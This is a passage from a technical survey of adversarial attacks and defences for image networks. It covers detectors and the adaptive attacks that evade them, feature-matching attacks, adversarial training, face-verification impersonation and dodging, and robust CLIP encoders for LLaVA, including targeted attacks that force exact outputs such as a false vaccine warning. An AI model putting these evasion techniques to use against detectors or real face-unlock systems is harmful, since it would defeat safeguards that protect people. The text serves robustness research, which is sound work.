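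Metzen and colleagues' detector is a second neural network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input. It detected 99% of simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, it detected 81% while rejecting 28% of natural images, even though the attack did not try to avoid detection. When Carlini and Wagner included the detector in the attack's loss, the attack always succeeded. The average ℓ_2 change it needed rose from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still too small to see.

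Li and Li's detector applies principal component analysis at successive convolutional layers and accepts an input only if it passes a test at every layer. The first layer's test caught 62% of altered digits but also rejected 37% of natural ones, and these false rejections accumulate over the layers. The full detector rejected 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, so Carlini and Wagner did not need an adaptive attack to show that it fails.

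The third detector, from Feinman and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether an input's features are ordinary. It estimates how densely training images of the predicted class fill the region around the input's features in the last hidden layer, and rejects inputs in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10 it failed against a label attack that was not designed to evade it. In 80% of cases the adversarial image was in a denser region than the original photograph. This counts against the view that label attacks leave an image's features in empty space between the classes. Sabour and colleagues found that their label-attack images fitted in badly among natural neighbours, but they used a different network and a different measure. Label attacks evidently leave a trace in the features in some cases and not in others.

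On MNIST, the density test worked against attackers who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner beat it without a guide by adding a penalty for low density to the label loss. The average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice it. The detector could therefore still have some value when attackers are limited to a change between those two sizes. Tests of the smallest successful change don't measure this.

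The most resistant of the ten detectors, also from Feinman and colleagues, compares the network's outputs rather than its inner features. It runs the network many times with random units switched off and rejects an input if the predictions vary. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks that used Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive loss. Their second loss favoured inputs that many copies of the network, each with random units switched off, classified as the target label, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it had to change images about five times as much as usual, but people still couldn't see the change.

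None of these attacks matched a guide's features, and neither did the attacks Bryniarski and colleagues used to break four newer detectors. One of the four was Dense Layer Analysis, which trains a second classifier on the activations of a network's dense layers. In all four cases, the protected classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and the detector's AUC fell below 0.5, even though the attacks had to reach randomly chosen target labels.

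### Neighbours in feature space

The deep k-nearest neighbours classifier (DkNN) should be a good test for feature matching. At each of several layers, it finds the 75 training images whose features are closest to the input's, and it chooses the label that best fits all these neighbours. It also gives each prediction a "credibility" score, which is low when the neighbours disagree more than they do for natural images. An image that PGD has altered to change the label often still has neighbours from its original class in the lower layers.

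*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* tests its defence with a feature-matching attack. The attack finds the image of another class whose first-layer features are closest to the input's, then alters the input to match those features, on the assumption that a match at the first layer will carry through to all the others. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits with a budget of 0.3 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), and on 70.0% of images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a budget of 0.1. The paper notes that the successful images had changed visibly, often into something that a person might also misread, and describes the defence as robust to the adaptive attacks considered.

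Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, thought this attack was too strict. The attacker needs enough neighbours with the wrong label and has no need to imitate any single image. They chose 75 training images x_i of one wrong class and minimised

Σ_i Σ_k σ( ‖φ_k(x′) − φ_k(x_i)‖ − r_k )

over all the layers k that the classifier uses. Here r_k is the typical distance from an image to its 75th neighbour at layer k, and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. A training image that is already close enough to count as a neighbour contributes almost nothing, so the attack spends little of its budget on bringing that image closer. They rebuilt the defence for MNIST, where it classified 98.83% of unaltered digits correctly, and compared the two attacks.

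| Size of the change | Accuracy, one guide at the first layer | Accuracy, many neighbours at all layers |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞ up to 0.2 | 88.91% | 17.44% |
| ℓ_2 of about 3.4 on average | 50.04% | 0.59% |

Both attacks are feature-targeted and perturb the input to produce a wrong label. Testing with only the original paper's attack would overestimate robust accuracy by more than 70 percentage points at an ℓ_∞ budget of 0.2. The designers had reported a 19.6% success rate at a budget of 0.3, but the newer attack left no digit correctly classified at that budget. The original attack had to match features at the first layer, which is the hardest layer to match. Its weakness fits the pattern in the previous section, where matches close to the input were much less accurate than matches at deeper layers.

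These figures count only wrong labels. With a credibility threshold of 0.1, the defence still accepts 28% of the altered digits made with a budget of 0.2 and 43% of those made with 0.3. The attack changes the label of about 83% of digits at the smaller budget, so roughly 23% of all digits are both misclassified and accepted. The threshold also reduces accuracy on natural digits to 91.15%, which is very low for MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner did not design the attack to raise credibility, and they expected simple tuning to get more images past the threshold. Some of their altered digits are also ambiguous to a person, so the defence designers' objection about large budgets is still partly valid.

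### Trapdoors

Shan and colleagues tried to make attacks leave a detectable trace, rather than relying on one that attacks happen to leave. During training, they plant a backdoor for each label, which they call a trapdoor or honeypot. Each is a small pattern that makes the network output that label. An attacker who follows the gradient tends to end up at a trapdoor because it offers an easier route to a wrong label than the network's natural weaknesses do. The defender records the average activations that the pattern produces, called its signature, and rejects any input whose activations are too similar to it.

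The trapdoor detector caught at least 94% of altered images from six standard attacks. Raising an attack's confidence had defeated LID, but trapdoor detection stayed between 97% and 100%. In the basic threat model, the attacker has the network's weights but no access to the detector. Shan and colleagues also considered a stronger attacker who knows everything about the trapdoors.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, took two and a half hours to break the first version of the honeypot defence. He combined a loss on the label with a term that moves the activations away from the trapdoor's signature. With an ℓ_∞ budget of 8/255, optimising a weighted sum of the two lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same sum and failed, and Carlini could not explain the difference. Optimising one term at a time lowered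 the AUC to 0.02, so the detector scored nearly every adversarial image as less suspicious than the natural ones. An attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it, because ordinary adversarial images for the network share it.

This attack is partly feature-targeted because one of its terms acts on inner activations, but that term moves them away from a known point instead of towards a guide. Moving away is enough because the detector checks only whether the activations resemble the trapdoor signature, so they can be as unusual as the attacker likes in other ways. Closely matching a natural guide should also work, since the detector's similarity score depends only on the activations, but neither Carlini nor the later attackers needed a guide.

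Shan and colleagues responded by computing the signature from randomly selected neurons, and the defender can change the selection at any time. In their preliminary tests on MNIST, Carlini's attack with full knowledge of the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the first version, but only about 40% of the time when the signature used 5% of the neurons. Bryniarski and colleagues then attacked a version with random neurons on CIFAR-10. The defenders had reported a 2% attack success rate for a budget of 0.01, but with that budget every attack succeeded at a false-positive rate of 5%. When the threshold was strict enough to reject half of all natural images, 93% of attacks still succeeded.

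### Detectors from 2024 to 2026

Researchers are still proposing detectors, and they test them in different ways. Some detectors read a network's internal representations, so replacing the network changes their inputs. *GraphRectify* (October 2026) presents a method for transferring such a detector from one network to another. Its final evaluation uses attacks designed with knowledge of the detector to cause misclassification and evade detection at the same time.

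*Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) is less demanding in this respect than *GraphRectify*. It trains auxiliary networks to cluster a classifier's intermediate features more tightly, so that adversarial inputs are easier to separate. It reports results against a one-step gradient attack, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack, all of which target labels. It also finds that combining its refined features with DkNN improves detection. But Sitawarin and Wagner's attack showed that DkNN's measured robustness can depend heavily on whether the attacker targets labels, one guide or many neighbours, so gains against label attacks are weak evidence of robustness to the other two.

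A detector can also be trained against attacks that target both it and the classifier. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeatedly generates such attacks, using methods that include the one from Bryniarski and colleagues, and trains the detector on the results. The detector then no longer relies on accidental traces of standard attacks, but it may still depend on traces of whichever attack it was trained on.

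It is unclear whether anyone has tested these detectors against feature matching, and the right test would depend on what each detector measures. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector based on inconsistency between layers. Matching features only near the output could leave the inconsistency this detector is meant to catch, so a fair test would have to match lower layers too. *FeatureLens* (2025) classifies inputs using only 51 statistics of the image, such as its frequencies, edges and texture, and reports stable accuracy on attacks that were not in its training data. An attack that matches a guide's features inside the network doesn't directly control those statistics and may fail for that reason alone, so an adaptive attacker would have to add them to the loss.

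## Classifiers trained to resist perturbation

When a classifier has no detector, an attacker gains nothing by giving an altered image ordinary features. Feature matching is then useful only if it finds errors that label attacks miss. It can do this when a defence has flattened the label loss without making the network more robust. Against a network that resists perturbation, it will probably find fewer errors than label attacks do, because matching another image's features usually requires a much larger perturbation than crossing the nearest decision boundary.

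### Where the two gradients differ

Label attacks and feature-matching attacks both use the Jacobian J to turn a direction in feature space into a change in pixels. J depends only on layer k and the layers below it. The label attack takes its direction from the layers above, while the feature attack takes it from the guide.

A defence that damages gradients above layer k therefore hampers only the label attack. For example, if the logits are so far apart that the softmax rounds to exactly 0 and 1, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, but the distance to the guide still has a usable gradient. Damage below layer k hampers both attacks. The 2020 defence k-winners-take-all zeroes all but the largest activations in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can switch which units survive. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein measured 32.34% under the targeted DLR attack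 and 20.44% under the Square attack, which uses no gradients. The gradient of a feature loss near the output would pass through the same discontinuous layers, so there is little reason to expect that loss to do better than DLR.

Even when the damage lies entirely above layer k, a different label loss may avoid it as well as a feature attack does. A feature attack that outperforms PGD with cross-entropy may therefore show only that cross-entropy was a bad choice of loss.

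### Adversarial training with a label loss or a feature loss

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimisation outside them. At each step of training, PGD alters a batch of images to raise their label loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. PGD attacks the next batch using the new weights. Training this way is slow. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) counts eight forward and backward passes per step for Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, seven for the attack and one to update the weights, compared with one in total for ordinary training.

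If PGD always found the true maximum of the loss, a cross-entropy below log 2 ≈ 0.69 on a training image would mean that the true class kept more than half the probability everywhere within the budget, so no allowed perturbation could make the classifier mislabel that image. But PGD can miss the maximum, and good results on training images don't guarantee good results on new ones.

A feature loss can replace the label loss on both sides of the formula. The attack then maximises ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖², and training adjusts the weights to minimise it. A network that gives every image the same features would minimise this loss but be useless, so a classifier also needs a label loss on the unaltered images. The approach also suits image encoders, which may not output labels.

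*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) combines the two kinds of loss differently. Its attack maximises a feature distance, but training chooses the weights that minimise the label loss on the resulting images. Zhang and Wang point out that this is no longer a minimum of a maximum, because the attack and the weights optimise different quantities. The argument about log 2 also fails, because the perturbation that moves the features furthest need not be the one that raises the label loss most. A low training loss therefore no longer suggests that the worst perturbation is harmless. In the earlier example with two features, only one of the four corners farthest from the cat changed the label, so an attack that chose among them at random would produce a misclassified training image a quarter of the time.

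Vaishnavi and colleagues' own method trains a new network on natural images, without using an attack. The training loss combines a label loss with a penalty for the distance between the network's last hidden layer and that of an existing adversarially trained network. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, this trained a ResNet-50 about 18 times faster than adversarial training did, but accuracy was about 6% lower on natural images and 12% lower on adversarial ones. Much of a network's robustness evidently lies in its features, since another network can acquire it by copying them.

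| Training method | The perturbation maximises | The weights minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | label loss | label loss on the altered image |
| Feature distance on both sides | feature distance | feature distance, plus label loss on the natural image |
| Feature scattering | feature distance | label loss on the altered image |
| Robust representation matching | (no perturbation) | label loss on the natural image, plus distance to a robust network's features |

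### Feature matching against a robust network

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested whether adversarial training on labels also makes features harder to match. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained on Restricted ImageNet, using an ℓ_2 budget of 3.0 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They used PGD to alter one photograph so that its features at the last hidden layer came as close as possible to another's, under a series of limits on how much the photograph could change.

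On the ordinary network, the attack consistently got close to the guide's features while the picture stayed close to its source. On the robust network, it could not closely match the guide's features until the limit was far above 3.0. Engstrom and colleagues also ran the search with practically no limit. Images matched on the ordinary network still looked much like their sources, but those matched on the robust network came to resemble the guide, even when the search began from random noise or the guide belonged to a class absent from the training data. The researchers suggest that in a robust network, two images may need similar content to have similar features.

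This result was not guaranteed, because the training formula contains only a label loss. As with CaffeNet, most directions in the last hidden layer have no effect on the label. With nine classes, at most eight of a ResNet-50's 2,048 directions affect it, and adversarial training does not directly penalise movement in the rest. The result supports Tramèr and colleagues' expectation that matching logits would fail against an adversarially trained classifier.

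The robust network still makes mistakes within its budget. PGD on the label loss, at the same budget of 3.0, lowered its accuracy from 92.39% to 81.91%, so roughly one in nine of the images it had classified correctly got a wrong label. For a network trained in the same way on the full ImageNet, accuracy fell from 57.90% to 35.16%, a loss of nearly four in ten of its correct classifications. Running 100 steps instead of 20 made little difference.

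The toy network from earlier shows how both results can hold. Its dog logit exceeds its cat logit by 2φ₁ + φ₂ − 6. The source image is a cat at (0, 0), and the guide is a dog at (4.2, 0.8). Suppose robust training limits the attacker to moving each feature by at most 2.1.

| Attack | Lands at | Dog margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-targeted, guide at (4.2, 0.8) | (2.1, 0.8) | −1.0 | cat |
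| Feature-targeted, best of the five dogs as guide | (2.1, 1.3) | −0.5 | cat |
| Label attack | (2.1, 2.1) | 0.3 | dog |

The first attack closes about half the distance to the guide. It leaves φ₂ at 0.8 because raising it further would move the image away from the guide, even though this would also move the image towards the label "dog". The label attack uses the whole budget for both features. None of the five natural dogs works as a guide here, so trying more guides from this group would not help.

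A failed match is therefore weak evidence about robust accuracy. To rule out a wrong label, a defender would have to show that no allowed perturbation moves the features across any boundary. Failing to reach a few guides shows only that one search did not get far in a few directions. A match that produces a wrong label is much more informative, because it refutes the claim of robustness.

### Feature scattering and its later evaluation

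Zhang and Wang chose a feature loss partly to avoid "label leaking". An attack that uses the true label can leave a pattern in the image that is closely tied to that label, and the network may learn during training to recognise the pattern instead of the object. Their attack doesn't use the label, so it can't leak it in this way.

Their attack works on a whole batch at once. It computes the features of the n original images and the n altered ones, and gives each possible pair a cost:

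C_ij = 1 − cosine similarity of φ(x_i) and φ(x′_j)

It then finds the matching between the two sets with the smallest total distance, which may split one image's share among several partners. This total is called the optimal transport distance. The attack alters the images to increase it, taking a single step from a random starting point. Zhang and Wang define the features as the output of the network "upto the softmax layer", so the features may be logits.

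If two images in a batch swapped features exactly, each would have moved far from its own original, but the lowest-cost matching would pair each altered image with the other's original, and the total cost would be zero. The training attack is therefore not rewarded for making one image imitate another in its batch, which is how a feature-targeted attack uses a guide image. It searches for changes that push the set of altered images away from the set of originals.

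The results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 at first looked excellent. The first three rows of the table below are Zhang and Wang's measurements, and the last four are Croce and Hein's. The two studies used different adversarially trained networks, though both networks follow Madry and colleagues' method.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy, 20 steps | 44.9% | 70.5% |
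| PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps | 44.8% | 68.6% |
| PGD with the margin loss, 100 steps | 45.4% | 60.6% |
| Automatic PGD with cross-entropy | 44.75% | 64.42% |
| Square attack | 53.10% | 59.12% |
| Automatic PGD with targeted DLR | 44.28% | 37.29% |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks | 44.04% | 36.64% |

The classifier trained on feature distances led by about 15 points in the third row but trailed by more than seven in the last. AutoAttack's label attacks reversed the ranking without any feature matching. Training on feature distances had left many wrong labels reachable within the perturbation budget, and targeting each wrong class separately was the most effective way to find them.

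The original results contained warning signs. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered accuracy by eight points for feature scattering but raised it slightly for adversarial training, so the new network's apparent robustness depended on the attacker's choice of loss. On SVHN, increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, which suggests that the attack had not converged at 20 steps. Another warning sign appears in Croce and Hein's figures, where the gradient-free Square attack was stronger than their PGD with cross-entropy against feature scattering but over eight points weaker against adversarial training.

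Zhang and Wang checked for misleading gradients by testing their network on adversarial images made on other networks. Images from an undefended network left accuracy at about 89%, and images from a second network trained with feature scattering left it at about 80%. Both attacks were weaker than PGD on the network itself, which Zhang and Wang took as evidence that the training had worked. But this check reveals a problem only if the transferred images lower accuracy more than the direct attack does, and images aimed at the wrong loss on one copy of a defence are unlikely to work well against another copy.

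It is also hard to tell which parts of the method helped. When Zhang and Wang compared each image only with its own altered copy, accuracy under the 100-step margin attack fell from 60.6% to 50.6%, close to the 50.3% they got when they used labels to choose the perturbations. They concluded that matching across the batch was important. The later tests covered only the full method, so the ten-point difference could be real robustness or could come from a loss that was harder for this particular attack to maximise.

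### Inner layers as an aid to a label attack

*Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) also attacked feature scattering, along with six other published defences, through their inner layers. Its method, LAFEAT, uses a network's features without trying to match them to a target. In its simplest form, the attacker attaches a small classifier to one inner layer and trains it to predict the image's label while the network's own weights stay fixed. PGD then changes the image to raise this classifier's loss, without using the network's real output. Images made against an early layer often fooled the defended networks' final output too.

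The full attack adds a classifier h_l to each residual block, a group of layers with a shortcut around it, and combines their logits:

Σ_l λ_l · h_l(φ_l(x′))

The weights λ_l add up to 1 and determine how much each layer contributes to the combined logits. PGD maximises a label loss on these logits, and Yu and colleagues then test the resulting image on the original network, without the added classifiers. The attack has the same goal and threat model as an ordinary untargeted attack. The inner features affect the loss only through the labels that the added classifiers assign to them.

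LAFEAT can help if the upper layers have flattened the loss, because a classifier attached lower down gives the attacker a gradient that bypasses them. The wrong features that the attack produces then pass through the rest of the network. Yu and colleagues found that, in an ordinary network, an attack on the 17th layer produced discrepancies that grew in the layers above. But later layers may still recover the right label after an error at an inner layer, so the final test on the original network is essential.

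Yu and colleagues reported that LAFEAT was stronger than the best existing attacks across a wide range of defences, and that using the inner layers made it converge faster. They concluded that evaluators should stop treating a network as a single function from image to logits. However, LAFEAT also uses momentum, a schedule of step sizes, a replacement for cross-entropy and multiple targets, all of which strengthen label attacks that use no inner layers, so its overall success does not measure what the features contribute. The attacks on single layers are better evidence, though they mostly show how weak PGD on the final output had been against those defences.

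The advantage seems smaller against ordinary adversarial training. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that the inner layers of networks trained with Madry and colleagues' method remained highly vulnerable when perturbed directly. But its input attack, designed to exploit this weakness, performed only about as well as PGD on several datasets. This attack differs from LAFEAT, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, though they are consistent with the idea that using inner layers helps most when the output provides a poor gradient.

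Like LAFEAT, the attack that broke *Ensemble everything everywhere*, described earlier, used inner layers to get a better gradient. It got a usable gradient by averaging the predictions of the defence's own inner classifiers, whereas LAFEAT's attackers have to train the inner classifiers themselves. Both attacks aimed for a wrong label and used no guide image.

### Classification by the nearest centre

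In one defence, the distinction between a label loss and a feature loss almost disappears. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, give each class i a fixed point μ_i in feature space, called its centre, and spread the centres as far apart as possible before training begins. The network then learns to minimise

½ ‖φ(x) − μ_y‖²

and classifies a new image by the nearest centre. They call this the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss.

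Pang and colleagues reason that softmax cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so a network can keep lowering it by pushing features further out, which leaves the training images thinly spread. The centre loss instead pulls each class into a dense cluster. They argue that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, and that a dense cluster provides enough of them locally. But the classification rule still gives a label to every point in feature space, however far from any cluster. An attacker can therefore change the label without reaching another class's cluster, for example by moving an image's features just past the midpoint of the straight line between two centres.

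Pang and colleagues needed logits to run standard attacks on this system, so they used the negative distance to each centre as its logit. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. That gap is wide enough to cause the rounding problem described earlier. Dividing all the logits by a large constant, a known remedy, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

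Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and used PGD to minimise ‖φ(x′) − μ_t‖² for each wrong class t in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% with an ℓ_∞ budget of 0.031. The attack is feature-targeted, with a class centre in place of a guide's features. It is also a multi-targeted label attack, because the distances to the class centres determine the label.

A little algebra makes the connection exact. The amount by which the true class's squared distance exceeds the target's is

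‖φ − μ_y‖² − ‖φ − μ_t‖² = 2(μ_t − μ_y) · φ + ‖μ_y‖² − ‖μ_t‖²

The ‖φ‖² terms cancel, so the expression is linear in the features, like the difference between two logits in an ordinary linear head. An attack can move an image across the boundary either by raising this difference or by moving the image's features towards μ_t, and neither method depends on the softmax.

The defence should therefore also fail against an attack with a good label loss, and it does. This is the network mentioned earlier that looked highly robust under cross-entropy but lost all its accuracy under targeted DLR, which uses no knowledge of the centres. The cross-entropy attack had missed perturbations that change the label, so someone who tried only that attack and the attack on the centres might have wrongly concluded that the defence was vulnerable in its features but robust in its labels.

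Pang and colleagues say that their defence improved robustness "even under strong adaptive attacks", but Tramèr and colleagues say that the paper analyses only standard attacks, such as PGD on cross-entropy. Either way, the original attacks did not use a loss that follows directly from the classification rule.

Croce and Hein also list a second network from Pang and colleagues. It presumably combines the centre loss with adversarial training, since its accuracy on natural images is lower than the first network's (80.89% compared with 93.52%). Its robust accuracy was 43.48%, lower than the reported 55.0%. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, which doesn't use centres, reached 44.04%. If the second network includes adversarial training, that probably accounts for nearly all its robustness.

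### What a robustness ranking leaves open

The most robust networks that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 used adversarial training or a variant of it. The highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255 was 59.53%, from a network trained with extra unlabelled images. Several defences that had been reported as more robust than Madry and colleagues' network turned out to be much weaker.

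Rankings of this kind depend on the attacks used. AutoAttack's components all target labels, so they could miss an error that only a feature loss would find. RobustBench partly allows for this. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* explains that the leaderboard gives two figures for each defence, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any source. A successful feature attack on a listed network would lower the second figure and leave the first unchanged. If the two figures agree, AutoAttack may be hard to beat on that network, or few people may have tried.

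A proof can limit how much accuracy any untried attack could remove. The strongest MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3, and its designers had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images keep their correct label under every perturbation within that budget. No attack within the budget, whether it targets labels, a guide image's features or anything else, can therefore lower the accuracy by more than another 0.64 points. Croce and Hein found that provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, so the only evidence of robustness for the adversarially trained networks was the failure of the attacks tried on them.

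## Systems that use the features themselves

Many systems use a network's features directly instead of a label. A phone's face unlock compares the features of two faces, an image search engine ranks stored pictures by how close their features are to the query's, and a chatbot that describes photographs passes features from an image encoder to a language model. An attacker of such a system wants to control the features, so robust accuracy over a fixed list of labels may not measure how vulnerable the system is.

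### Face verification

Face verification decides whether two photographs show the same person. Most of its users were not among the people whose faces the network learned from, so the network has no class for them and the system compares features instead. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a library for testing face networks, scale every feature vector to length 1 and accept a pair of photographs if

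‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖² < τ

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2s, where s is their cosine similarity, so the rule is equivalent to requiring a minimum similarity. An impersonation attack alters a photograph of one person until its distance to a photograph of someone else falls below τ. A dodging attack alters a photograph until its distance to another photograph of the same person exceeds τ. Both can use ordinary gradient steps within an ℓ_p budget.

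Whether an attack succeeds depends on τ. According to *AdvHat* (2019), the similarity that ArcFace, a widely used face network, requires rises from 0.328 if the system may wrongly accept one stranger in ten to 0.823 if it may accept only one in a thousand. Suppose an impersonator raises the similarity between their own photograph and the phone owner's from 0.05 to 0.60, and a person on a watchlist lowers the similarity between a new photograph and the stored one from 0.90 to 0.60. Both pairs now have a squared distance of 0.80.

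| Attack | Similarity before | Similarity after | Threshold 0.328 (τ = 1.344) | Threshold 0.823 (τ = 0.354) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 0.05 | 0.60 | accepted, attack succeeds | rejected, attack fails |
| Dodging | 0.90 | 0.60 | accepted, attack fails | rejected, attack succeeds |

A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. The impersonator has to remove only 16% of the straight-line distance to the owner's features to pass the loose threshold, but 57% to pass the strict one. Sabour and colleagues typically removed nearly nine-tenths of the corresponding distance on CaffeNet, though that is a very different network. A claim of robustness for a face matcher therefore needs to specify the threshold as well as the budget. *AdvHat*, which attacks ArcFace with a sticker worn on a hat, reports changes in similarity but no success rate for dodging, because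 that rate would depend on the threshold.

*AdvFaces* (2019) sets ArcFace's threshold so that it wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people. Its attack, built without access to ArcFace, pushed 64.53% of scores below that threshold in dodging, where the attacker tries not to be recognised, but got only 24.30% of pairs wrongly accepted in impersonation, where the attacker tries to match someone else.

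Yang and colleagues tested 15 ordinary face networks, nine defended ones and two commercial services. The most accurate networks were not substantially more robust than the others, and a network's architecture affected robustness more than its training loss did. Adversarial training was the strongest defence, though it reduced accuracy on unaltered faces and was slow.

A classifier that is robust on known people may still be poor at matching faces. As with CaffeNet, many directions in feature space leave every class score unchanged, but moving along them can change the distance between two faces. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) compared attacks on a face network's class labels with a version of Sabour and colleagues' feature matching. The feature attacks fooled verification more effectively. Detectors the team had trained on the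 label attacks also caught feature attacks. These detectors track an image's distances to typical members of each class through 16 blocks of the network, so an image that matches its target near the output could still be detectable from earlier blocks. An attack that included those distances in its loss would be a harder test.

### Identification and image retrieval

Massoli and colleagues also attacked identification, in which the system finds the stored faces whose features are nearest to the query's and returns their identity. Image retrieval works the same way, but with pictures of any kind. These systems may have no threshold, since they rank whatever they have stored.

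The attacker then needs the altered query's features to be closer to the guide's than to those of any other stored image. Let r be the distance between the altered query's features and the guide's, and let s be the distance from the guide's features to those of the nearest other stored image. By the triangle inequality, every other stored image is at least s − r from the query, so the guide is certain to come first if r < s/2. In a sparse collection, s is large and a rough match is enough. If the collection holds many near-duplicates of the guide, s is tiny and the guarantee rarely applies, but the attacker may not care which duplicate comes first.

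Sabour and colleagues' comparison of nearest neighbours is in effect a retrieval test. For most of their CaffeNet pairs, a search engine using the same features, given a picture that looked like the source, would have returned the top three results for the guide.

### Two ways to harden CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar features. To classify a photograph, a user writes one sentence for each possible label, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the sentence whose features have the highest cosine similarity to the image's. The labels can be different for every request. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which give written answers to questions about pictures, pass the image features through a small connecting network to a language model instead of comparing them with label sentences.

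*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) proposes TeCoA, a form of adversarial training that adjusts only the image encoder. TeCoA treats an image's similarities to a fixed set of sentences as logits and applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to them. It improved robustness over the original CLIP by more than 31 points, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

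*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with training on ImageNet's labels in this way. The loss covers only the sentences in the set, so training can distort an image's similarity to other descriptions. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a feature vector, so training may stretch or shrink the features without affecting the loss. This can disrupt the connecting networks in vision-language models, which receive the unnormalised features.

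Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or sentences. It looks for the encoder φ that minimises

average over x of [ max_{‖z − x‖_∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed. Because φ₀ already gives different images different features, an encoder can't satisfy this loss by giving every image the same ones.

If the maximum in the brackets is η² for some image, then every version of that image within the budget, including the unaltered one (z = x), has features within η of those the original encoder gives the clean image. If a component that uses the features has Lipschitz constant L, its output differs by at most L·η from what it would have produced with the original encoder and the clean image. This holds for any such component, including one built after the encoder was trained. In practice, PGD finds only a lower bound on η, so the argument explains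 the design but does not guarantee the result.

### Classification, captions and questions

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both kinds of encoder on ImageNet for two passes through the data, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. To check that their settings did not handicap TeCoA, they also trained a smaller encoder with Mao and colleagues' method, and it beat the original release on ImageNet. The results below use a budget of 4/255 for both training and attack. LLaVA's own weights stayed unchanged.

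| Test | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, clean | 74.9% | 75.2% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet accuracy, attacked | 0.0% | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| 13 other datasets, clean | 73.1% | 54.2% | 61.1% |
| 13 other datasets, attacked | 0.0% | 31.9% | 32.4% |
| LLaVA captions (CIDEr on COCO), clean | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| LLaVA captions, attacked | 3.1 | 35.3 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA answers to questions (VQAv2), clean | 74.5% | 63.2% | 68.3% |
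| LLaVA answers to questions, attacked | 0.0% | 31.7% | 30.5% |

TeCoA has the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet, by 11 points, but that lead disappears on the other 13 datasets. It also produces worse captions, with or without an attack. Label-based robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful an encoder will be to a system that doesn't use those labels.

But FARE scores higher than TeCoA on captions under attack because its clean score is higher to begin with. Both encoders keep about 40% of their clean caption score. On VQAv2 questions, TeCoA keeps about half of its clean accuracy and FARE about 45%. FARE's training damages the features less, which is useful, but these figures don't show that attacks do proportionally less damage to systems that use FARE.

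Measurements of the features fit this reading. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the original CLIP and the encoders trained at 4/255, pushing their features away from those that the original CLIP gave the clean image. The average squared distance reached 335.0 for TeCoA, 81.9 for FARE and 903.8 for CLIP. Before any attack, it was already 292.7 for TeCoA, compared with 47.6 for FARE, so most of TeCoA's drift came from its training. Retraining the language model on the new features might compensate for that drift, but FARE is meant to make such retraining unnecessary.

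Making a vision-language model produce one exact sentence is much harder than ruining its caption, just as reaching a random ImageNet class is harder than causing any error. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output six exact strings, such as a false warning about vaccines, on 25 images each. The attack succeeded every time with the original CLIP, but never with either encoder trained at 4/255, at budgets of up to 4/255. Those encoders still lost more than half their caption score under the untargeted attack at 4/255.

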